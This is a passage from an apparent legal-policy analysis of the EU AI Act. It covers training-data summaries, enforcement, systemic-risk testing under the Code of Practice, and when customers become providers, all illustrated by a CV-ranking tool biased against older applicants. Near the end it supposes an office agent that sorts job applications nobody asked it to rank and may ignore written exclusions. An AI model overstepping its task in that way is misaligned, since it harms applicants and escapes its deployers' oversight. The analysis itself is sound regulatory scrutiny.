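Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that could have made it generally valid across the EU. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. If it is, providers can rely on the Code, but they still get no presumption of conformity.

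### What the published summaries contain

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since the duty took effect without publishing meaningful summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of the data in their model cards, the short documents that accompany a model.

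In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched systematically for public summaries of training content and found five by 12 January 2026. They developed a grading method with 242 checks, 46 of which concern data collected from the web. They grade transparency by whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness by whether people can find and understand the document.

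Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. The lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin and applies the same method, found that most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It listed several omissions:

- No provider named the websites it had collected text from, although the template requires a list.
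- Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version.
- Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block.
- Some wording was too vague to check. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content.

The missing list of websites matters most for the software company, because it would be the best public clue to whether the training text included anything like its applicants' CVs.

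The lab's running tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small developers did best, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open model Apertus. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness. A company that chooses the most capable commercial model for its CV tool will probably get one of the less useful summaries.

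These grades come from a single lab that campaigns for more openness and designed its checks mainly for people who want to enforce their rights. A page may get a low usefulness grade partly because it is hard to find, which would matter less to a paying customer than to an author. The lab also can't fully check whether the information is correct, because only the provider knows what is in its data. But an omission such as the missing list of websites is easy to verify and doesn't depend on the grading method.

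The tracker also lists 46 models that apparently need a summary but don't have one. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, one summary might cover both.

This weakens the control reading in practice, because Paul and Nandy would have the software company rely on the public summary. The company could choose a model that has a summary and keep a copy, but the copy would usually contain little that helps anyone judge a recruitment tool.

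### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models and restrict their availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

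The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler says the Office had been very cooperative before the requests. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries.

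The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The software company can use the reporting channel if its provider ignores a request. The channel may matter more than the fines, because the AI Office can't easily see which customers are waiting for an answer.

The AI Office can penalise a provider for missing, false or incomplete documentation, but it can't penalise one under Article 53 for training data that represent older people badly, because that article sets no standard for how well data represent people. For the public summary, the Office checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, but doesn't trace individual works in the training data.

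### When one company makes both the model and the system

If a model provider sells its own recruitment tool, the tool falls under the AI Office instead of the national authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. Recruitment is not among the exceptions, which cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions.

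The employers that use the tool remain under national supervision unless they belong to the same group as the provider. If the German authority suspects that the tool itself breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. It can inspect the provider's premises, order changes, and impose fines, as well as penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the provider fails to comply.

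Combined supervision helps the AI Office check data quality. From December 2027, it will be able to compare a company's technical documentation for the model with its Article 10 file for the recruitment tool. It could notice, for instance, that the documentation describes mostly English text while the tool ranks applicants in Austria. When the small software company sells the same kind of tool, the Austrian authority will have only that company's file and will have to convince the AI Office that it needs the model's documentation.

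## What the rules for models with systemic risk add

If the software company builds its CV tool on one of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, the model's provider must test the model and reduce the dangers it finds, as well as write documents. These are the only model rules that could make a provider look for a bias against older applicants. Whether they do depends mostly on which risks count as systemic.

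### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays classified as having systemic risk unless the Commission agrees.

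The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the number of business users and "the quality or size of the data set". This is one of the few places where the model rules mention data quality, and here good data can count towards designating a model as a systemic risk.

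*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. These duties don't depend on a stated use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, they apply whether the provider offers the model separately or inside a product. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the Omnibus does not change Articles 51 or 55.

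The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### The steps in the Safety and Security chapter

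*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. A company that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks and runs light tests throughout the model's life. The company must also complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

Suppose the provider is assessing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. After it identifies the risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It then analyses the risk by reading the research, interviewing experts and testing the model, for instance by measuring how much better people do at a task with its help. The testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, so that a weak prompt doesn't make it look harmless. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe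 the harm would be.

Next, the provider compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For a risk like this one, these must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The provider adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider can't release the model until it has taken measures such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to vetted customers. It then has to start again from the identification step.

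Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The provider sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and generally has to update it at least every six months for its most capable models.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the chapter to improve AI safety if enough companies adopt it. But providers set their own acceptance criteria, so its effect depends largely on how critically the AI Office reads their reports.

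### Which risks providers must assess

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For other risks, each provider compiles its own list from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples that providers must consider, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. It also lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that might cause a systemic risk. But if a provider concludes that one of the example risks doesn't meet the definition of a systemic risk, it can leave that risk out of the rest of the process.

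The first draft of the Code, in late 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, wanted to drop the words "large-scale", because companies were likely to build these models into many kinds of decisions. The second draft made discrimination an optional risk, and the third kept it on the optional list, which Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called "shockingly broad". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that Recital 110 of the Act explicitly names harmful bias and discrimination.

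The final text is a little firmer than the third draft, since providers now have to draw on the examples. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, welcomed the code's provisions on fundamental rights. But he and several colleagues complained that last-minute changes had weakened risk assessment.

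### Where the chapter deals with data

The chapter mentions training data in several places, but mostly in examples:

| Part of the process | What the provider does | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Reviews training data, for instance for planted documents | No, a suggested method |
| Safety measures | Filters and cleans training data that might give the model undesirable tendencies | No, a suggested measure |
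| Evaluation | Gives its testers information such as relevant training data | Yes, as appropriate |
| Evaluation | Keeps test questions out of the training data | No, one way to show that tests are sound |
| Outside testing | Does not train on outside testers' inputs or results without permission | Yes |
| Security | Checks training data for tampering | Yes, or an equivalent measure |
| Report to the AI Office | Describes the training data in outline and how they differ from those of its other models | Yes |

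The check for tampering is useful against planted documents like those in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A provider can look for such documents without knowing who its customers are.

None of these points sets a standard for how relevant, representative or complete the data must be. Filtering comes closest, but the provider judges the data by whether they make the model more dangerous. Removing papers on dangerous viruses, for example, would make the data better for the purposes of this chapter but worse for a biology tutor. No point in the table would rule out a collection of text that hardly mentions older workers.

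### Whether any step would catch the bias against older applicants

Suppose the model behind the CV tool gives applicants over 55 lower scores than equally qualified younger ones. None of the four compulsory risks covers this. The provider must consider non-discrimination when it compiles its list, but it can then plausibly argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because much smaller models also show social biases. One could reply that employers let a model rank applicants only because it is capable enough to read a CV and give convincing reasons. Both arguments fit the definition. The provider makes the first decision, and it has less work to do if it leaves the risk out.

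If a provider decides that a bias is not a systemic risk, the later steps in the Code of Practice don't apply to it, and no one at the company has to be responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks, but the Code requires this only for systemic risks.

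If the provider puts discrimination on its list, the chapter becomes much more demanding. The provider has to test for the bias under conditions that match the model's expected use, and it can't release the model until the result meets its criteria. But the provider sets those criteria, and nothing requires the test CVs to come from Germany or Austria or to include many older applicants. It might change the dates of birth on a few hundred English CVs, find little difference and do no further testing.

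Incident reporting would apply even if discrimination were not on the list. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and EU law bans age discrimination in employment. If a signatory learns that its model directly or indirectly led to such a breach, it generally has 15 days to send the AI Office a first report. This could reveal the bias, but only after applicants have missed out on jobs and someone has noticed the pattern, which a rejected applicant can't see from a single rejection.

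The information may not reach the right company either. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act doesn't require system providers to tell the model provider about serious incidents, or the model provider to warn other companies that build on the same model. The Code improves on this slightly by requiring signatories to tell downstream providers about any channels for reporting incidents. But if the software company reported the bias only to the German authority, as the Act requires, a competitor using the same model might never hear of it.

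At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information might help detect bias in hiring, which may appear only in ordinary use. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the previous meeting concentrated on forecasting and harmful manipulation.

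The software company will probably learn little from this. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a provider that has left out discrimination has no reason to mention it. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned of a similar problem in the third draft, where providers could argue that they did not need to tell downstream developers about optional risks they had not selected.

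### Whether discrimination belongs in these rules

The main defence of the chapter is that the Act divides the work. The model rules deal with large-scale dangers that no downstream company could control, such as help with biological weapons, and the high-risk rules deal with ordinary uses such as recruitment. The software company knows the jobs, the applicants and its own prompts, all of which affect the ranking. The Commission seems to accept this division. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found in August 2025 that the Code meets Article 55's requirements, although the Code doesn't make discrimination a compulsory risk.

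Context is difficult to account for in model-level testing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, warned in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that looking only at models and ignoring their context would handle some risks badly. Hugging Face was criticizing the first draft, but its point also supports leaving hiring bias to the companies that make hiring tools.

Critics answer that a flaw repeated in thousands of products is itself a large-scale harm. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, described these models as single points of failure that can spread discrimination to countless applications. For example, suppose 100,000 qualified older people each apply to five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, so around 32 people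 are rejected by every employer. If all five tools run on one model and make identical mistakes, 20,000 people are rejected by every employer.

Real tools would fall somewhere in between, because their prompts and job descriptions differ. But this kind of harm is hard to detect under the high-risk rules, since each company assesses its own product. A small company with 40 older applicants in its test set can only roughly measure its error rate for them, whereas the model provider could test tens of thousands of CVs once for all its customers.

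The critics therefore have the better argument on testing. The chapter already requires providers to match their tests to the expected use, and recruitment is such an obvious use that providers can't claim they didn't know the context. Blocking a model's release is harder to justify, because a provider might have to withhold a translation or programming tool over a bias that a recruitment company could correct. Requiring providers to test for common forms of discrimination and give downstream providers the results would avoid that problem, but the chapter does not require this.

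### Compute as a measure of risk

All these duties apply only to models in the class, which in practice mostly means models that pass the compute threshold. Meyers and colleagues set out the case for this threshold. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage and attract more users. Compute is also easy to measure objectively, and a provider can estimate it before anyone has tested the finished model. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, after which the AI Office can look more closely.

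The main objection to the compute threshold is that developers can increase a model's abilities without much more training compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may inherit many of the large one's abilities and risks while staying below 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the original model if the original provider makes it, but not if another company does. A fixed threshold also encourages companies to try to stay just below it. Meyers and colleagues note that even supporters of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds would become less useful if more compute stopped improving performance.

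They suggest the number of users as a possible alternative, because it is easier to measure, harder to manipulate and doesn't favour a particular technology. Their project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, but a user threshold wouldn't obviously benefit companies of that size. The threshold would work less well for dangers such as biological weapons, where a model with very few users could still do great harm.

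For discrimination, however, the number of users is a better measure than training compute. The harm from a model's bias against older applicants grows with the number of applicants it ranks, and there is no strong reason to expect the bias itself to grow with compute. A distilled model used in a thousand recruitment tools could fall outside the chapter, while a much larger model that nobody uses for hiring would fall under it. The Commission could designate the smaller model because of its business users, but the provider would still decide whether to put discrimination on its list.

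## Who becomes responsible when a general-purpose model gets a specific use

Under the rules for the most capable models, the company that turns a model into a recruitment tool is largely responsible for addressing bias against older applicants. That company is easy to identify for the CV tool, because it states the tool's purpose in writing and sells the tool. Often, though, no company sets out to make a recruitment tool. For example, an employer buys a chat assistant for the whole office, and a recruiter later pastes 30 CVs into it and asks for the best five. An authority would then have to decide whether the assistant has a high-risk purpose and, if so, which company is responsible for its data.

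The seller may have given the assistant that purpose by how it describes the product, or the customer may have done so by adapting the product to its own needs.

### Uses the seller does not exclude

Lawyers have disagreed about whether a seller can keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class just by describing it as something else. Gardhouse and colleagues call the question unsettled because authorities might look at how people use the system instead. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes an answer for general-purpose AI systems.

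Under paragraph 12, an authority looks at everything the seller has written about the system, including the instructions, sales material, technical documentation, contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If these present the system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the authority treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

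A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid this result. If the terms forbid using the product for recruitment but the website shows a manager using it to sort candidates, the website counts against the seller. Any limits must appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all the materials.

The reasoning follows from the definition of intended purpose, which relies on the provider's own statements. A company that advertises an assistant for any office task has in effect stated that screening applicants is one of its purposes. Without a rule like this, providers could avoid the high-risk requirements by describing their products vaguely. A firm that wrote "for ranking office applicants" would have to meet all of those requirements, while a competitor could sell "help with everything" to the same recruiters and meet none.

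The draft also keeps the intended purpose separate from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. The two paragraphs are compatible only if the seller's exclusions determine whether a foreseeable use is intended or misuse. A recruiter who uses the assistant for recruitment is misusing it if the seller has consistently ruled that out, but if the seller is silent, the same foreseeable use counts as intended.

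### Whether every assistant would be high-risk

One objection is that this could cover every assistant on the market, because any current chat assistant can compare a CV with a job description, and every seller can foresee that recruiters will try it. Gardhouse and colleagues read the draft as making general-purpose systems high-risk unless their providers explicitly exclude high-risk uses in all relevant materials.

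An assistant without such exclusions would need data that suit recruitment, exam scoring, credit decisions and the rest of Annex III all at once. The data would have to represent Austrian office workers, Portuguese students and Finnish borrowers. This is the most extreme form of the difficulty with pre-training data, and no seller could realistically meet the test.

Article 25(1) of the Act gives another reason to read paragraph 12 narrowly. It has a rule for customers who give a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk before, so lawmakers must have expected some of these systems to be sold without being classified as high-risk. If paragraph 12 covered nearly all general-purpose AI systems, that rule would rarely apply.

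The objection is weaker than it looks, because sellers can avoid the high-risk requirements by properly excluding high-risk uses, as most presumably would. In practice, they would have to choose between selling to recruiters and avoiding those requirements. A seller could no longer do both with an assistant that included ready-made prompts for shortlisting candidates.

For applicants, the benefit would be smaller. The draft requires the seller to describe the limits clearly, but not to make the assistant refuse to rank people, so a recruiter who has never read the terms can still paste in 30 CVs and ask for a ranking. A clear, consistent exclusion of high-risk uses also has a drawback for customers, because the seller then owes less help to a customer that goes ahead anyway.

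The wording could still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the consultation closed on 23 July after a one-month extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system.

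### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) moves the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk

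The rule on brand names comes from product law. If a recruitment agency sells a software company's CV tool under its own brand, the agency becomes the provider, though the two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract.

A change to an AI system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. Under the Guide, roughly speaking, a change is substantial if it takes the product beyond its original risk assessment, for example by creating a new hazard. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change hasn't affected.

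This test needs an earlier assessment for comparison, which a general-purpose assistant usually lacks. For an assistant that isn't high-risk, Article 25(1) therefore depends on a change of purpose, whether or not anyone has altered the software. Combined with paragraph 12 of the draft, this gives the following results when an employer has an assistant rank applicants:

| The seller's materials | Provider of the high-risk system |
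|---|---|
| Present ranking applicants as a use | The seller |
| Present the assistant as useful for anything, without consistent exclusions | The seller, if the draft stands |
| Consistently exclude recruitment | The employer |

In the last row, the duties fall on the company that knows least about the data and may never have tested the assistant on CVs.

### Building and changing a CV-ranking tool

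In the paper, written for CERRE's Regulatory Lab, Schnurr tests these rules on invented cases. In one, a company licenses a chat assistant and uses it to build a recruiting tool that works much like the CV tool. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the model.

The software company with the CV tool is in almost the same position, except that it builds on a model instead of a finished assistant. It is therefore the provider of a new system without relying on Article 25(1).

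The result should also be the same if the assistant's seller had forgotten to exclude recruitment. The assistant might then already be high-risk, and the rule on changed purposes covers only systems that are not already high-risk. But a company that sells the recruiting tool under its own name would still be a provider. The seller would keep the high-risk duties for the assistant it sells to other customers.

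A customer can also become the provider by changing a finished tool. Schnurr imagines a retailer using a CV tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department reconfigures the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The data support this, because the vendor did not train or validate the tool on performance reviews, so its Article 10 file doesn't show whether the tool can judge who deserves a promotion.

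The retailer might instead rank only outside applicants but use the tool for every job it advertises, from warehouse work to accounting. Schnurr treats this as a grey area because the use stays within one entry in Annex III. The definition of intended purpose suggests a stricter answer, since it includes the specific context of use. A tool that the vendor tested on shop assistants may be as unreliable for accountants as the office tool is for bus drivers. If extending the tool to new jobs didn't count as changing its intended purpose, nobody would have to check the data for those jobs.

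But a court might find that the retailer hasn't changed the system and has only broken its duty to follow the instructions. That would be simpler, and probably fairer if the retailer used the tool to fill a single accounting vacancy. A retailer that adopts the tool for all its recruitment has a weaker case for being treated as only a user.

Other changes look more like maintenance. The HR department might regularly retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could change its accuracy for different groups. Or it might use the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which would change the rankings without any new code or training data.

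The vendor can largely settle such cases in advance. If it has tested the whole range of settings and planned for retraining, a customer that stays within those limits has done nothing unforeseen. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines who has to reassess the system later. A narrow assessment is probably cheaper for the vendor, but it makes customers more likely to become providers by accident.

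### Office assistants in HR and teaching

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also use it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

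Summaries seem safer than comparison tables. According to Wilson Sonsini, the draft guidelines list a system that organises the information in CVs to help recruiters search them as an example of an exempt system. They also state that a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human decision. A table comparing five candidates by experience comes close to evaluating them, particularly if the recruiter reads nothing else.

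It is also hard to tell who has changed the assistant's purpose, because a few recruiters' habits aren't obviously a decision by their employer. A reasonable test would be whether the employer told staff to use the assistant that way. An employer whose HR handbook tells staff to compare candidates using the assistant has given it that purpose, but an employer whose recruiter does so against company policy has not. An employer that knows about the practice and lets it continue should probably count as having approved it, since otherwise the rule would reward employers for ignoring it.

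Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's proportionate, risk-based approach. This concern is fair, because a firm with 40 employees would need technical documentation, suitable test data and a conformity assessment just to produce a few comparison tables a month. Most such firms would probably never realise that the rules applied to them. But companies that sell office assistants, including CERRE's member Microsoft, also benefit from a high threshold. It would allow assistants to influence thousands of hiring decisions without anyone having tested them for that use.

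The university case is easier. Teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions from their course materials and to write sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the draft guidelines class university grading systems as high-risk, but drafting questions doesn't evaluate anyone. It is also hard to imagine what representative data for this use would be.

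Writing sample solutions comes closer to being high-risk, because a mistake in one could lower the grade of every student who answered correctly. However, the teacher can check a single solution before it affects anybody, which is much easier than checking 300 grades. It would make sense to leave both uses outside the high-risk class and to treat the assistant as high-risk only once it starts reading the students' answers.

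### An agent that drifts into a high-risk task

The rules work worst when no person chooses the use. Schnurr describes a seller that adds planning and tool use to its general assistant so that the assistant can act with little supervision. Once a company connects this agent to its internal systems, the agent might contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. For example, if someone asks it to clear a manager's inbox, it might sort the job applications there into promising and unpromising ones.

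Article 25(1) applies to a company that has changed the system's purpose. Here the employer only asked for a tidy inbox, and the seller may never have mentioned recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the provision is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions as a single system when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A seller can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among an agent that reads emails, one that extracts qualifications and one that sorts. But this doesn't determine who the system's provider is.

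Paragraph 12 may be more useful here than Article 25(1), because it doesn't require anyone to have made a decision about recruitment. A seller that offers an agent for "all your office work" can foresee that it will come across job applications, so the seller would be the provider unless it consistently excludes high-risk uses. If it does exclude them and the agent ends up doing recruitment work anyway, nobody is clearly responsible for the agent, and nobody will have compared its data with the job it is doing. A written exclusion alone is particularly weak for agents, since the agent itself may ignore it. It would be reasonable to expect sellers to back up their exclusions with technical limits, such as having the agent stop and ask before it sorts applicants.

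### When the vendor swaps the model

Most vendors that build on a general-purpose model will eventually replace it with a newer version. In Schnurr's example, the replacement significantly changes the accuracy of a tool that ranks applicants. The vendor is already the provider, so it remains responsible. Whether the tool needs a new conformity assessment depends largely on whether the first one anticipated the change.

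Replacing the model is one of the biggest changes for data quality, because all the data behind it change at once. Suppose the old model misjudged 5% of younger applicants and 20% of those over 55, and the new one misjudges 4% and 30%. If 4% of applicants are over 55, the average error falls from 5.6% to about 5.0%. The vendor could announce an improvement even though the error rate for older applicants had risen by half. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should also count significant changes in bias and robustness as signs of a substantial modification, and this example shows why accuracy alone would not be enough.

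A vendor should not be able to avoid reassessment just by writing in its first assessment that it will move to newer models, because the exception for planned changes would then cover almost anything. The Act has a more specific rule for systems that keep learning after sale, which exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented. The same standard would work for model swaps. A plan would then have to set out the tests each new model must pass, including the largest acceptable error for older applicants.

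A vendor's system can get worse even if the vendor changes nothing. In Schnurr's hospital example, the provider of a system that scores patients' surgical risk updates it with data on more recent patients. The update is planned and makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. But a separate warning system on the ward uses those scores to set how sensitive its alarms are, and it may work less well after the update because its developers validated it on the old scores. Something similar could happen to the CV tool if the model provider updated the model behind the API. The software company should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun its tests before moving to the next.

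The Act also restricts testing a new model on real applicants. Software companies often test a new version on a random share of their users to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, real-world tests require a plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and generally the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr notes that a trial inside a product already on sale could also count as deploying the modified system, which might require a new conformity assessment first.

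### The guidelines that are still missing

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. In a footnote to its draft classification guidelines, the Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when customers become providers. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which has separate entries for the value chain and substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published either set by early December 2026.

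Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as European guidance on medical device software already does. Routine updates would normally be exempt. Providers might have to check periodically whether many small updates had added up to a substantial change, although Schnurr notes that this would add to their workload.

The safeguard seems worth the burden for recruitment tools. A vendor that adjusts its prompt every two weeks makes 26 changes a year. If each change raised the error rate for older applicants by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would go from 20% to nearly 28% in a year. No single change would stand out, and a vendor with only 40 older applicants in its test set could not reliably detect even the whole increase.

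### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a model as well as of a system, and then has the documentation duties described earlier. The Commission explained when this happens in its July 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but set out how it intends to enforce the rules.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

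A company above that threshold must comply at once, even if the original model is old enough to qualify for the transition period until August 2027. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. However, the company has narrower duties than the original developer. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the company's technical documentation and training summary need to cover only the modification. For example, a company that fine-tuned a model on job applications would describe those applications, and the original provider would describe the web text used to train the original model.

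Hardly anyone will reach the threshold. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 operations falls short by a factor of about 3,300. Because the threshold is relative, the gap widens as models get bigger:

| Training compute of the original model | One-third threshold | Shortfall of a 10^21 fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 33 times |
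| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 330 times |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 times |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 times |

Even 10^21 operations would be a lot for the software company. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The company's 10,000 CVs of 500 words contain around 7 million tokens, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on them three times would take 6 × 10^11 × 7 × 10^6 × 3, or about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. The threshold for a model originally trained with 10^25 operations is roughly 260,000 times higher. To reach it, the company would have to train the model on about 5.6 trillion tokens.

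The Commission deliberately set the threshold high and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, expects only a few modifiers to become model providers. There is a good case for this, since small firms that adapt models to their trade would struggle to meet the duties of a model developer. In the CV tool's case, the extra paperwork would also add little, because the software company already has to meet Article 10 for its rated applications, which is stricter than a duty to describe them.

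But compute is a poor measure of how much a company's data change a model, as the experiments with planted documents and fine-tuned image models showed. The compute threshold is only an indicator, so the AI Office could in principle treat a modification that used much less compute as significant. The modification would still have to affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A fine-tuned model that gives lower scores to older applicants can do just as many things as before, just as well, so the modification probably wouldn't count as significant.

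The gap matters most for companies that sell adapted models instead of finished tools. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 old hiring decisions and sells it to makers of recruitment software. The fine-tuning is far below the threshold, so the firm isn't a model provider and doesn't have to publish a training summary or give its customers the Annex XII document. If it sells only the model, it isn't the provider of a high-risk system either, so Article 10 doesn't apply to it directly. The original model provider's documents don't mention the hiring decisions, because the firm added them later. Yet those decisions probably affect who gets an interview more directly than any other data in the final product.

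## What upstream suppliers owe the maker of a high-risk system

A firm that fine-tunes an open model on old hiring decisions and sells it to makers of recruitment software may have no documentation duties of its own, but its customers still need to know what those decisions contain. Two rules in Article 25 of the Act should get such information to the company responsible for the finished product. Article 25(2) applies when that company takes over an existing AI system, and Article 25(4) applies when it builds a system with other companies' models and tools.

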